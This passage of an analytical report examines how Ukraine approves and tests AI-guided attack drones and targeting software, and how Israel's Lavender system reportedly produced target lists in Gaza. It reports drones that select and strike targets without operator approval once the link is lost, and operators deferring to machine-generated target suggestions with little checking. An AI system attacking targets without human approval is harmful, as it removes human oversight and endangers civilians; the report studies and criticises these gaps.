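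Delay is also harmful because a new technology's advantage does not last. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* cites executives in Ukraine's defence industry who said that Russian forces had once needed a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation, but now sometimes needed two or three days. A module that spent six months in approval could reach the front after Russian forces had changed their jammers and camouflage.

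### Brave1 and the early trials

The company can begin with Brave1, a state-backed cluster that the Ministry of Digital Transformation set up in 2023 to bring together developers, investors and military units. Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026), a study that graduate students wrote for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, describes how Brave1 works. In 2025 Brave1 awarded grants of $5,000 to $180,000. An expert panel rates each application on novelty, technical complexity, maturity and potential to scale.

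Brave1's experts then help test the product away from the front. If the results are encouraging, the experts may assign it to an army unit with suitable experience and needs. As few as a quarter of the programs with grants reach this stage, so Brave1 filters out weak products.

It is less clear whether anyone screens out unlawful or dangerous drones. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* states that legal experts and ethicists also help assess every Brave1 project against Ukrainian law and the law of war. The article gives no source for this, and the four grant criteria cover neither. The claim could still be true if lawyers review projects separately from the grant scoring. A published checklist, or an example of a project the lawyers rejected, would make it much stronger.

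### Codification, from several months to ten days

The Defence Ministry registers new equipment through a process called codification. This gives the product a NATO stock code, so the armed forces can order it and account for it like any other item.

Before it applies, the company writes a test program and runs the tests. It then submits five items: a description with the declared performance, the test program, a test report covering each declared characteristic, draft technical specifications and the design documents. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Codification of military equipment samples*, officials check the papers and a commission compares the test results with the declared performance. If they match, the commission recommends the product for a code.

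Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has sharply cut approval times. Rozgon's *The Ministry of Defense has accelerated the supply of new weapons* describes the old procedure and the 2023 reform, and the ministry's *Only five documents* covers the 2024 reform.

| Period | Time to approval | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2023 | Up to several months, in six stages | None. An order approving the equipment for use took about a month by itself. |
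| From November 2023 | 20 days | The government abolished that order and allowed testing in combat. |
| From May 2024 | 10 days | The ministry removed duplicate reviews of the same documents. |
| From March 2026 | No new figure | A product no longer needs official confirmation that the forces urgently require it. |

These figures measure slightly different things. The ten days apply only if the documents are in order, and they exclude the months a company may spend on its own tests. A company that cannot run its own tests may ask to use a military range, but the ministry warns that this can take longer.

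Much of the time saved came from reducing paperwork, which probably didn't reduce the evidence available to reviewers, as when Replicator's organisers put three offices on one call. The combat testing rule in Ukraine's 2023 reform is different because it exempts weapons that do well in battle from additional tests. The ministry gave the Bohdan, a Ukrainian self-propelled howitzer, as an example.

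That rule makes sense for a howitzer, whose barrel and truck chassis work in much the same way from month to month. Software that recognises vehicles is more sensitive to its surroundings. Good results against dark trucks on snow in January don't establish how well a module will recognise the same trucks under leaves in June.

The government relaxed the rules further on 2 March 2026, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026). Manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications and register them without the state customer's agreement. The Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* explains that a manufacturer's quality certificate is enough for a drone purchase, with no further state oversight. The manufacturer takes full responsibility for quality.

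Codification tests a product against its maker's own claims. If a company declares that its module can hold a lock on a moving car at 500 metres, it has to prove that. The commission has no figure to check for how often the lock jumps to another car unless the company declares one. A buyer could ask for that figure, but the published procedure does not require it.

A change to a product already in production requires new tests, which the ministry calls type tests, if the change improves performance or alters the operating conditions. The company writes the test program, agrees it with a military representative and may run the tests at its own site. On a literal reading, retraining the guidance software to detect targets despite new camouflage would seem to require type tests, but a team that updates its software every few days would find it hard to comply.

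### Who buys the drone

Once the drone has its code, the state can buy it in bulk through the Defence Procurement Agency. The ministry merged its purchasing bodies into that agency on 1 January 2026, according to *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes* (Rozouvan, 2026). In March 2026, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency announced an order under which the ministry bases its drone requirements on battlefield data and each product's performance in combat (NACP, 2026).

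Columbia SIPA found that more than 1,500 units also have the authority to buy for themselves, and that orders on Brave1's online market take no more than seven days on average to process and deliver. Soldiers leave public reviews there, and units can pay with points they earn by submitting video of successful strikes. Charities and local governments that supply the army can also buy there.

Brigades and corps still get most systems directly from producers rather than through this market, and many units then modify them in their own workshops. Since 2023, state customers have also been able to buy uncodified small civilian drones and convert them for combat. A unit could therefore buy an uncodified quadcopter, fit an AI guidance module in a workshop near the front and fly a combination that no commission has examined.

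| Step | Who judges the drone | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Brave1 grant | A panel of experts | Novelty, complexity, maturity and potential to scale |
| Early trials | Brave1's experts, then soldiers | Whether it works and suits the unit |
| Codification | A ministry commission | Whether test results match the maker's claims |
| State purchase | The ministry and its purchasing agency | Demand and results in combat |
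| Direct purchase | The unit | Its own needs and other units' experience |

The published rules do not require anyone, at any step, to examine how the AI fails, whether its use would be lawful or what danger it poses to civilians. Tests of whether the drone hits its target reveal only the kind of AI failure that the buyer would notice anyway.

In July 2025 the ministry explicitly suspended its flight rules for all single-use drones, along with some maintenance requirements. The suspension ends three months after martial law does, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. The March 2026 changes to codification, as the ministry describes them, have no end date, so the lighter checks on drones could outlast the emergency that justified them.

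In spring 2026 the government also started an experimental scheme in which the Defence Ministry buys new products for units to test in combat. If the units find a product effective, it can then enter regular supply, according to UNN's *Ukraine launches new procurement model for defense innovations*. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said innovations had previously reached the troops unsystematically. The scheme makes combat testing more orderly, but it also confirms that Ukraine often does operational testing during fielding, whereas the Pentagon's rules place it before fielding.

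### The 2026 guidance trial

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced the results of a trial that compared guidance modules from seven companies. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and lock on from at least 500 metres away. The pilot then let go of the controls, and the drone had to hit the vehicle by itself. All the drones were multirotors larger than ten inches that could carry at least two kilograms.

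Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven teams passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase. The ministry did not give the total number of flights. Under these rules, there could have been as many as 21, if every team made all three attempts, or as few as 14, if every team stopped once two hits or two misses had decided its result.

Two hits say little about one company's module. By the calculation used earlier for clean trials, a drone that hits twice in two attempts could still plausibly miss up to 78% of the time. The pass mark can also be turned into odds. If a module hits with probability h on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least two hits in three is

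3h² − 2h³

| Module's real hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% |

A module that misses half the time has a 50% chance of passing. The one company that failed may have been unlucky, because even if all seven modules had a real hit rate of 80%, there would be about a 54% chance that at least one would fail.

The seven results are more informative together. If every module hit only half the time, six or more companies would pass in about 6% of such trials. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these modules, as a group, can usually hit a moving vehicle under the test conditions, but it is poor evidence for ranking the companies and cannot show that any one module is reliable.

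The ministry's account mentions no jamming, decoys, smoke or bystanders. The lack of jamming matters less than the lack of other vehicles and people, because a jammer defeats an ordinary drone by cutting off its pilot, and a pilot letting go of the controls has much the same effect. With only one vehicle on the range, the software had no wrong target to pick, so the trial measured how often the drones missed but could not show how often they would hit someone else.

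A short test could show how often a drone's lock moves to the wrong vehicle. The organisers could drive two similar vehicles across each other's paths, or send a van behind a shed and a car out from the far side, and count how often the lock switches. A few dozen passes without explosives would reveal more about mistaken targets than all the live attacks in the trial.

Ukrainian units were already using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets when the ministry held what it called the first large-scale test of the technology under a single scenario with clear criteria. The test helped decide which products the state would buy in quantity, but not which ones soldiers could use.

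The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It did not publish the starting number or the number of attempts. The increase could mean that the software had improved, or that units had launched ten times as many guided drones with the same software. The figure is good evidence that the technology is spreading, but it does not measure the error rate.

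### Ukraine's duty to review weapons

Ukraine has had a duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I since the protocol took effect for it on 25 July 1990 (*Додатковий протокол до Женевських конвенцій від 12 серпня 1949 року*, 1977). The duty continues during the war because Article 36 applies in wartime as well as in peacetime, as Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. A shorter review may satisfy the duty, but Ukraine must still conduct one.

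Ukraine's Ministry of Defence recognises the duty to conduct legal reviews under Article 36. In 2024 it published a voluntary report on how it carries out the law of war, with a section on these reviews. In the foreword, the minister at the time called war "an ultimate test for legal obligations" that states declare in peacetime.

The available evidence does not show how the ministry applies the duty to guidance modules. The published steps of codification do not include a legal review, and no Ukrainian review of such a module is publicly known. Lawyers elsewhere in the ministry may have done one without publishing it, or they may have decided that the module needed no review because it was only a part for a weapon that was already lawful. If neither happened, the ministry ignored the check, in the terms used for the American cases, because Ukraine has no legal power to exempt itself.

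There is a good case that the module needs a review. The US Army requires a new opinion when soldiers' changes to a weapon substantially alter its intended use or expected effects. A drone that loses its link usually crashes or drifts off course, but one with a guidance module completes an attack that nobody can stop. Reviewing every small change would be impractical in a war, but the Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* argues that reviews need not be burdensome, though they must be systematic, meet a minimum standard and take place at a high level of authority. A brigade workshop does not have that authority by itself.

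Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026) recommends that Ukrainian forces use an autonomous drone in combat only after technical certification, an Article 36 review and a check that its emergency shut-off works. These are recommendations, so a unit that skips all three breaks no rule in the document. The guidelines also warn that the lack of clear regulations for Ukraine's forces could lead to violations of the law of war.

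These recommendations may not cover last-stage guidance, because they apply to drones that select targets without further human action, and a drone whose pilot marks the target does not do that. The guidelines' advice for all drones still applies. It includes calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military, which the pilot cannot do once the link to the drone is lost.

The problem grows with the time the drone flies alone. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. A bus can pull up beside a truck in that time, but a careful pilot can look at the road before marking the truck and judge that this is unlikely. If a later version let the pilot mark a target from five kilometres, the drone would fly alone for three minutes and the pilot's judgment would be much less reliable. A legal review could address this by setting a maximum lock distance. Neither codification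 nor the trial, which set only a minimum distance, would produce such a limit.

### The ethical principles

When the ministry announced the trial, it said that it and Brave1 follow ethical principles for AI in defence, but it did not list them. The only commitment it described is that a human still decides to carry out each strike, which is consistent with how last-stage guidance works.

Ukraine has also aligned itself with the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to the Cairo Review. The declaration is not binding, but the Cairo Review describes it as emphasising human control and ethical safeguards. CSIS found that the Ukrainian government had declined to regulate military AI so that developers could respond quickly to soldiers' needs, and that the Ministry of Digital Transformation preferred voluntary guidelines and had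 no plans for rules in the defence sector. Those findings date from the earlier part of the war, and policy may have changed since.

As far as the public record shows, Ukraine never required anyone to do a responsible-AI review of the American kind, so it had none to waive or shorten. Without that requirement, the principle that a human makes the decision is a promise about how pilots will act, and its strength depends on what they do when they are tired, under fire and looking at a blurred screen.

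### Whether combat feedback can replace trials

A critic could conclude that Ukraine reviews only whether the drone hits its target. Manufacturers test their drones against their own claims and certify the quality themselves. The big trial counted hits. The market gives points for hits, and good reviews presumably go to drones that achieve them. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on images from cheap cameras can tell a tank from a person, but that distinguishing a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved". That task is therefore left to the pilot, and no step in the approval process checks how well the screen and software help the pilot do it.

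Defenders of the system can answer that Ukraine does test its drones in combat, on a larger scale than any proving ground could match. Drones struck about 820,000 targets in 2025, according to Columbia SIPA, or more than 2,200 a day. Only some of those drones had AI guidance, but a few weeks of use by several brigades would still measure a module's hit rate far better than three attempts on a range. It would also test the module under real conditions, including jamming and an enemy trying to hide. Engineers work beside the soldiers and can correct a fault within days. A long trial would produce cleaner data, but the version tested would be out of use by the time the trial ended.

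Ukrainian soldiers also have reasons to care about targeting mistakes. They fight mainly on their own territory, where the people near a target may be fellow citizens and a nearby vehicle may belong to another Ukrainian unit. A unit would stop buying drones that hit its own trucks.

The defenders have the better argument about how to test whether a drone hits its target. Rapid feedback measures the hit rate under the conditions that matter and keeps measuring it as they change. The measurement is flawed because pilots choose when to use the guidance and may save it for easier targets, but a three-shot trial has larger flaws.

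Feedback works much less well for mistaken targets. Last-stage guidance takes over completely when the link fails, and the pilot loses video at the same time. Unless a second drone is watching, nobody may know what the first one hit. The unit may record a strike that killed a farmer as a miss or a lost drone, or not record it at all, and the farmer's family cannot report it through the market's reviews. A low rate of known mistakes could therefore mean that the software is good or that nobody saw the errors, and the system has no routine way to tell which.

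Better records would narrow that gap without slowing approval. Geneva Call advises units to keep a detailed log of every mission, store the video and check afterwards for civilian casualties. The drone could also save the last image on which the pilot marked the target and send it before the link fails. If Brave1 gave units points for reporting that a drone had locked onto the wrong target, as it does for a confirmed hit, manufacturers would learn about faults that now go unreported.

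### Brave1 as a model for the United States

Columbia SIPA's study recommends that the Defense Innovation Unit adopt parts of the Ukrainian system. It proposes one online market for all approved commercial equipment, training that helps soldiers write useful feedback, and a version of the points system. It adds that the lessons need adjusting to American law, attitudes to risk and democratic accountability. None of the three main recommendations concerns legal review or tests of how AI behaves.

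The study discusses safety mostly as a matter of training and cost. It warns that a market that sells equipment without doctrine or instruction may leave units poorly trained and lead to misuse and waste. It also lists safety standards for ranges and live fire among the sources of friction at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. These standards do slow programs down, but they also prevent deaths during trials.

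The larger difficulty is that the United States would be copying Ukraine's market without being at war. Ukraine can justify light checks before fielding a drone because its units see immediately afterwards how it performs in combat. An American unit that bought a guidance module in 2026 might use it for years only in exercises, against targets that its own side had arranged. The unit's five-star reviews would reflect how easy the drone was to fly, and the military would not get much evidence about the module's errors until the first weeks of a real conflict. CSIS recommends a structured system for collecting feedback on how American drones perform in Ukraine, which would avoid part of this problem by adding combat evidence without removing any check at home.

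Drawing on the war in Ukraine, two US Army officers believe the Army's central office for legal reviews cannot keep up with changes to weapons software. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough consider an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that targeting software no longer recognises them. Engineers could retrain the software within hours, but if the change is substantial, the weapon needs a new legal opinion from the central office.

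They propose letting lawyers in the field make preliminary reviews, or having the central office approve a basic system and lawyers in the field review later changes. They also want a stricter definition of a substantial change, so that units know when retraining a system requires a new legal opinion. Any of these would speed up the review and keep a lawyer involved. For the Ukrainian guidance module, the second option could mean one full review of the basic design, with a limit on how far from the target a pilot may lock on. Lawyers in the field could then do a short check whenever an update extended that distance or added a new kind of target.

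## Targeting software and autonomous strikes tested in combat in Ukraine

Codification approves one version of a drone, but a later software update can change what the drone recognises and how much it does without a pilot, without changing the airframe or the stock code. Ukrainian forces also find targets with software that runs on servers, tablets and phones and isn't tied to a particular drone. They learn how well these programs work largely by using them in combat.

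### How Delta finds targets

Delta is Ukraine's battle-management system, which combines drone video and other reports on the enemy in one shared picture. Development began in 2016 and continues at a Defence Ministry technology centre. The Insider's *General AI* describes its main parts:

- Delta Monitor, a live map of Ukrainian and Russian positions
- Vezha, which collects drone video and analyses it with AI
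- Target Hub, which distributes targets among neighbouring units
- Mission Control, which tracks drone crews, their launch sites, routes and tasks.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a truck under some trees. Vezha marks the truck on the video, a soldier checks the image, and Target Hub passes the target to a nearby unit with an attack drone. Yurii Myronenko, the Defence Ministry's inspector general, said in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that the AI detects a target and recommends an attack, but the operator decides.

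Developers also use the footage to build the next version of the software. People label the objects in video frames, and developers train a model on the labelled frames, adding new frames as vehicles and camouflage change. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study, found that Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly.

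This process corrects only the errors that somebody notices. If Vezha marks a tractor as a howitzer and a soldier rejects the suggestion, the frame becomes a counterexample for training. If the soldier accepts it and a drone destroys the tractor, the frame could enter the dataset labelled as a howitzer, and the next version would learn the mistake unless annotators caught it using other evidence.

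Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that operators are much of a safeguard. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he called the human-in-the-loop idea "a nonsensical argument", saying that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI. Delta's records could test this, but neither the software's error rate nor the rate at which soldiers reject its suggestions is public. If 10% of the suggestions were wrong and soldiers rejected only 1%, they would be accepting most of the errors, which would support Hoskins's view.

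Ukraine also uses foreign software. Palantir's programs help plan long-range strikes and combine satellite images, according to The Insider. Ukrainian military intelligence plans drone routes with a system called PRISMA, which analyses where Russian defences intercepted earlier drones. A routing mistake mostly endangers the drone itself.

Mistakes could be more serious with the Hornet, an attack drone from Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Its software looks for details such as a vehicle's size, black military licence plates and painted Z markings, then offers targets for an operator to confirm. The Insider reports that if the drone loses its link to the operator, it selects a target and attacks on its own. Under the US definition, that ability would make the Hornet an autonomous weapon even if operators confirm most of its targets. How often it acts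 alone would depend heavily on Russian jamming.

### A detection rate without a false-alarm rate

Ukraine's target-detection software processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry does not give the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the software marks something that is not a target. Without it, nobody can calculate how far to trust an alert. The share of alerts that are correct is

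dT / (dT + fN)

where d is the share of real targets that the software detects, T is the number of real targets, f is the share of other objects that it wrongly marks, and N is the number of other objects. Suppose drones film 1,000 military targets and 99,000 other objects, such as cars, sheds and farm machines. The software finds 700 of the targets in every row of this table.

| Other objects wrongly marked | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
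|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 88% |
| 1% | 990 | 41% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 12% |

The accuracy of alerts depends as much on the surroundings as on the software. If only 100 of the 100,000 objects are military, 41% of alerts are correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, instead of 88%. A model that does well over trenches may therefore do badly over a village behind them.

The 70% figure is limited because analysts can count only the targets that somebody eventually found. A gun that both the software and the soldiers missed does not lower the figure.

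An analyst at a screen can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but a drone that attacks without an operator would attack the wrong object. The ministry names two of the most common uses for models trained on its data. One is the last-stage guidance that Ukrainian drones already use. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not explain whether that logic can include an attack that no human has approved.

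### The combat-data platforms

In March 2026 the Ukrainian government adopted a resolution that lets companies and foreign partners train AI on combat data, as UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* reported. Two platforms now offer such training. One of them, Brave1 Dataroom, was created with Palantir and mainly serves developers of software that detects and intercepts drones. By May more than 100 companies were using it to train over 80 models.

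Avengers Labs covers a wider range of targets, with five million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from Delta. The ministry announced access for Ukrainian companies in August. Britain secured access in an agreement that the British and Ukrainian leaders signed on 24 August, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*. Livingstone (2026) reported a month later in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defence ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses. Denmark followed with a letter of intent in November, according to Singsit (2026) in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*.

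The controls on these data mainly protect Ukrainian soldiers and secrets. The ministry anonymises the footage and delays its release. Developers send their code to the platform and cannot copy the data, and outside firms audit the platform's security every year. Applicants must have no Russian owners or businesses, be under no sanctions and stay out of occupied territory. The ministry's summary includes no test that a model must pass before a company builds it into a weapon, though the full terms in the government's resolution may include more requirements.

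Developers can measure their own models on the platform by submitting validation code, which typically runs a model on frames held back from training and counts its mistakes. The results are useful evidence, but the developer chooses what to measure. The held-back frames may also come from the same flights and seasons as the training data, and because of the delay, even the newest frames may show camouflage the enemy has abandoned. Ukraine's ministry could easily add a set of frames that only testers see, as the Pentagon's manual requires, because it already controls the data and the computers that run the code.

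The ministry's list of what the frames show doesn't mention civilians or civilian vehicles. Many must appear in the background of the frames, but a model learns to tell ambulances from armoured carriers much more reliably if someone has labelled the ambulances.

These gaps matter more for the uses Britain is considering. It particularly wants technology that works fully when communications fail or satellite navigation is unavailable, which is when an operator is least able to correct a mistake. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". Britain and Denmark are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so they must review the legality of any new weapon they develop this way. Since British companies cannot download the dataset, British testers would have to use other footage or arrange to run their tests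 inside Ukraine's platform.

### Who re-tests an update

The manufacturer does most of the testing of software inside a drone and runs any type tests that the codification rules require. It is not publicly known how often makers of guidance software run these tests after retraining it.

The centre that develops Delta also created the dataset and the platform. No public document names a separate tester who must approve an update to Vezha before it reaches units. The ministry may have such testers and keep their work secret, but on the available evidence, developers probably check their own updates and soldiers find the remaining faults.

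Gerald Mako argues in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that military rules were not designed for this pace. Institutions set rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and maintain it, but these steps do not allow for an update a week later that greatly expands what it can do.

A basic check would still fit into a wartime schedule. The ministry could keep a fixed collection of difficult images, such as those of tractors, ambulances, Ukrainian vehicles and surrendering soldiers, and test every update on it overnight. Images are much cheaper than test flights. If an update makes no mistake on 3,000 images of ambulances, each from a different flight, its error rate on similar images is probably below 0.1%.

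### The reported autonomous strike

An update can also remove the operator. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that a military unit had tried fully autonomous drones on Russian soldiers about two years earlier. The magazine published the story on 10 June, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

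Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then searched for targets and attacked them. They sent back no video, and nobody could call them off. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Soldiers later inspected the area with piloted drones and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* adds that Kokhanovskyy was not present and described the mission as a test that "we never implemented" more widely.

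UNITED24 Media wrote in August that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence of such killings. Many outlets have covered the story, but they repeat the same interview without corroborating it. Kokhanovskyy did not name the unit, and Ukraine's government had not confirmed the test by mid-August. The timing is also unclear. Glavnoe reported that the test took place during counteroffensive operations, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, closer to three years before the interview. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a smaller local attack.

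Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in autonomy. Small Wars Journal reported in June that the drone maker wanted Ukraine's rules changed and was building an autonomous battery of 64 interceptor drones. But the account does little to promote the technology, since it describes a possibly forbidden test with a modest result, which the military did not repeat on a larger scale. The test probably happened in some form, but its details are unproven.

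Even if every detail is accurate, the test provided little evidence about the drones. The two soldiers and the truck account for only two or three of the ten drones. The other seven or eight may have crashed, found no target or hit something that the inspection missed. If three drones hit three lawful targets and the others hit nothing, the chance that each strike hits a wrong target could still plausibly be as high as 63%, by the formula for a series of trials with no errors.

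### Whether anyone approved it

The published accounts mention no order, waiver or legal review. It is also unclear which Ukrainian rule applied, because descriptions of it differ. According to UNITED24 Media, the Defence Ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify the target in the final stages. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage. Mako describes a ban on any use of AI in the final stage of interception. Mako's description is probably too broad, since it would seem to forbid the guidance modules that the ministry itself recommends buying. These accounts do not name or date the document that contains the rule. UNITED24 Media also writes that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons.

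If the ban already existed, either a senior official lifted it, which waived the check, or the unit ignored it. If the ban came later, the mission broke no national ban. In every case, even though the mission was called a test, Ukraine still had to review the weapon under Article 36, and the law of war required the unit to direct its attack only at military targets.

Lawyers from Ukraine's own drone forces have since helped to write guidelines, which Geneva Call published in January 2026. The mission would have contradicted their call for human control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack. The guidelines also recommend that a drone that loses its link should return to base, shut down or make itself harmless, and the Hornet's reported behaviour contradicts this too.

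Officials have continued to promise human control while talking about reducing it. In April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office, called for drones that can identify targets independently, according to Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026). His reported remarks were about finding targets, and an operator could still approve the attack. At the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke, other officials indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. In September the ministry repeated that a human decides whether to carry out each strike.

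### What earlier studies found

CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for its March 2025 study and concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". AI helped with tasks such as navigation and recognising targets, but humans still decided whether to attack. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones, all of which people steered remotely.

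The Institute for the Study of War (2025) also concluded in June 2025 that Russia and Ukraine had both struggled to bring machine-learning drones to the front, and had turned instead to drones that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armoured vehicle and then veer away at the last moment.

Kokhanovskyy's account could still be true despite these findings. Dozens of interviews could easily miss one secret trial, and the Lancet's failures suggest why most of the ten drones might have hit nothing. The studies also describe 2024 and early 2025, when AI-guided drones were rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, or about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. AI guidance had become far more common by the September 2026 trial, so the finding that a human always chooses the target may be out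 of date. The reports about the Hornet and the ministry's description of area searches both suggest that it is, though neither proves that such drones now attack people without approval.

### Combat as a test

The Insider argues that no laboratory or test range can reproduce the conditions of a real front, where developers receive constant feedback from troops. This argument is strong for interceptor drones. Ukraine's air force raised the share of Russian Shahed attack drones it intercepted from 83% to 91% in six months. How much AI contributed is unclear, but the interception rate is a sound measure because people usually notice when a Shahed gets through and explodes.

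The argument is weaker for drones that attack people and vehicles without sending back video, because their mistakes often go unseen, as do those of last-stage guidance. Suppose that 20% of strikes hit the wrong target, and that observers confirm 80% of the hits on military targets but recognise only 10% of the mistakes. Out of 100 strikes, they would record 64 good hits and two errors, an apparent error rate of 3%. Data from 10,000 strikes would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 3% instead of 20%.

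CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, but adds that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to hit within a "reasonable radius" and not at an exact point. Harm to a bystander within that radius would therefore not lower the success rate.

Mistakes are more likely to be discovered when the victims' side controls the ground. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia computing module with readable object-recognition code in the drone's wreckage. The code shows that the drone could recognise objects, but does not alone prove that it chose the target without an operator. When a Ukrainian drone hits a farmer's car behind Russian lines, Ukrainian engineers cannot examine the wreckage, and they have good reason to distrust Russia's account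 of the strike.

Combat testing also exposes people who never agreed to take part. Safety staff can clear a test range, but when a drone searches a stretch of front for targets, the trial includes everyone there, such as medics, residents who stayed behind and soldiers trying to surrender. Defenders of combat testing can reply that civilians also suffer if Ukraine waits and loses ground. Hoskins is probably right to predict that any state facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible", but that does not justify skipping a check that takes one night.

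Russia also tests autonomous systems in combat, against Ukrainians. Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, and analysts warn that Russia's recent daytime drone attacks serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

Developers can test targeting software under much of the realism of combat while a pilot still decides what to attack. A piloted drone could run the search software in the background and record what it would have attacked, while the pilot chooses the real target. Engineers could then compare the two choices under real jamming and camouflage, and count wrong choices that would go unseen in a strike without video. The ten drones near Bakhmut sent back no video, so their makers could not learn what most of them had chosen to attack. The comparison would be affected by the pilots' mistakes,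 and it could not test the final dive. But more than 100,000 video streams pass through Delta each month, so it could soon cover thousands of cases.

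## Israel's Lavender target list in Gaza

Lavender, an Israeli program, reportedly searched records of people's phones, movements and contacts to produce a list of suspected members of armed groups, whereas Ukraine's targeting software mostly looks for vehicles and soldiers in video. According to Israeli intelligence officers, the army checked the list's accuracy about two weeks after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, then let units use it with little further checking. The Israeli military denies this.

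The army was short of targets at the time. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then head of the Israeli military, told the cabinet that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that there were not that many approved targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion essay, cites the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth for this exchange. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

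### How Lavender reportedly works

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, gives the fullest account of the system. It draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. Legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak explained Lavender's method in an interview with netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026).

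1. Analysts give the software data on a small number of confirmed militants.
2. The software compares everyone else in Gaza with them, using data such as phone locations, messages, payments and family ties.
3. Each person receives a score from 1 to 100 for similarity to the known militants.
4. Someone sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

Computer scientists call this positive-unlabeled learning, because the training data contain confirmed members but no confirmed civilians, and everyone else's status is unknown. The developers therefore cannot count mistakes by running the software on people whose status they already know, and have to investigate names from the list instead.

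The Washington Post reported that Lavender dated from 2020. Its sources said, according to The Jerusalem Post, that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed address and phone number. Another program, the Gospel, suggested buildings to strike. A third, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so the army could bomb them once they entered their family homes.

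### The check and the approval

The officers told Abraham that Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool before the war. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names from its list and judged about 90% to be correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list. It did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone.

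The list included as many as 37,000 Palestinians at its peak. Before authorising a strike, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the person was male. The officers said the army treated the software's output "as if it were a human decision".

### What the Israeli military says

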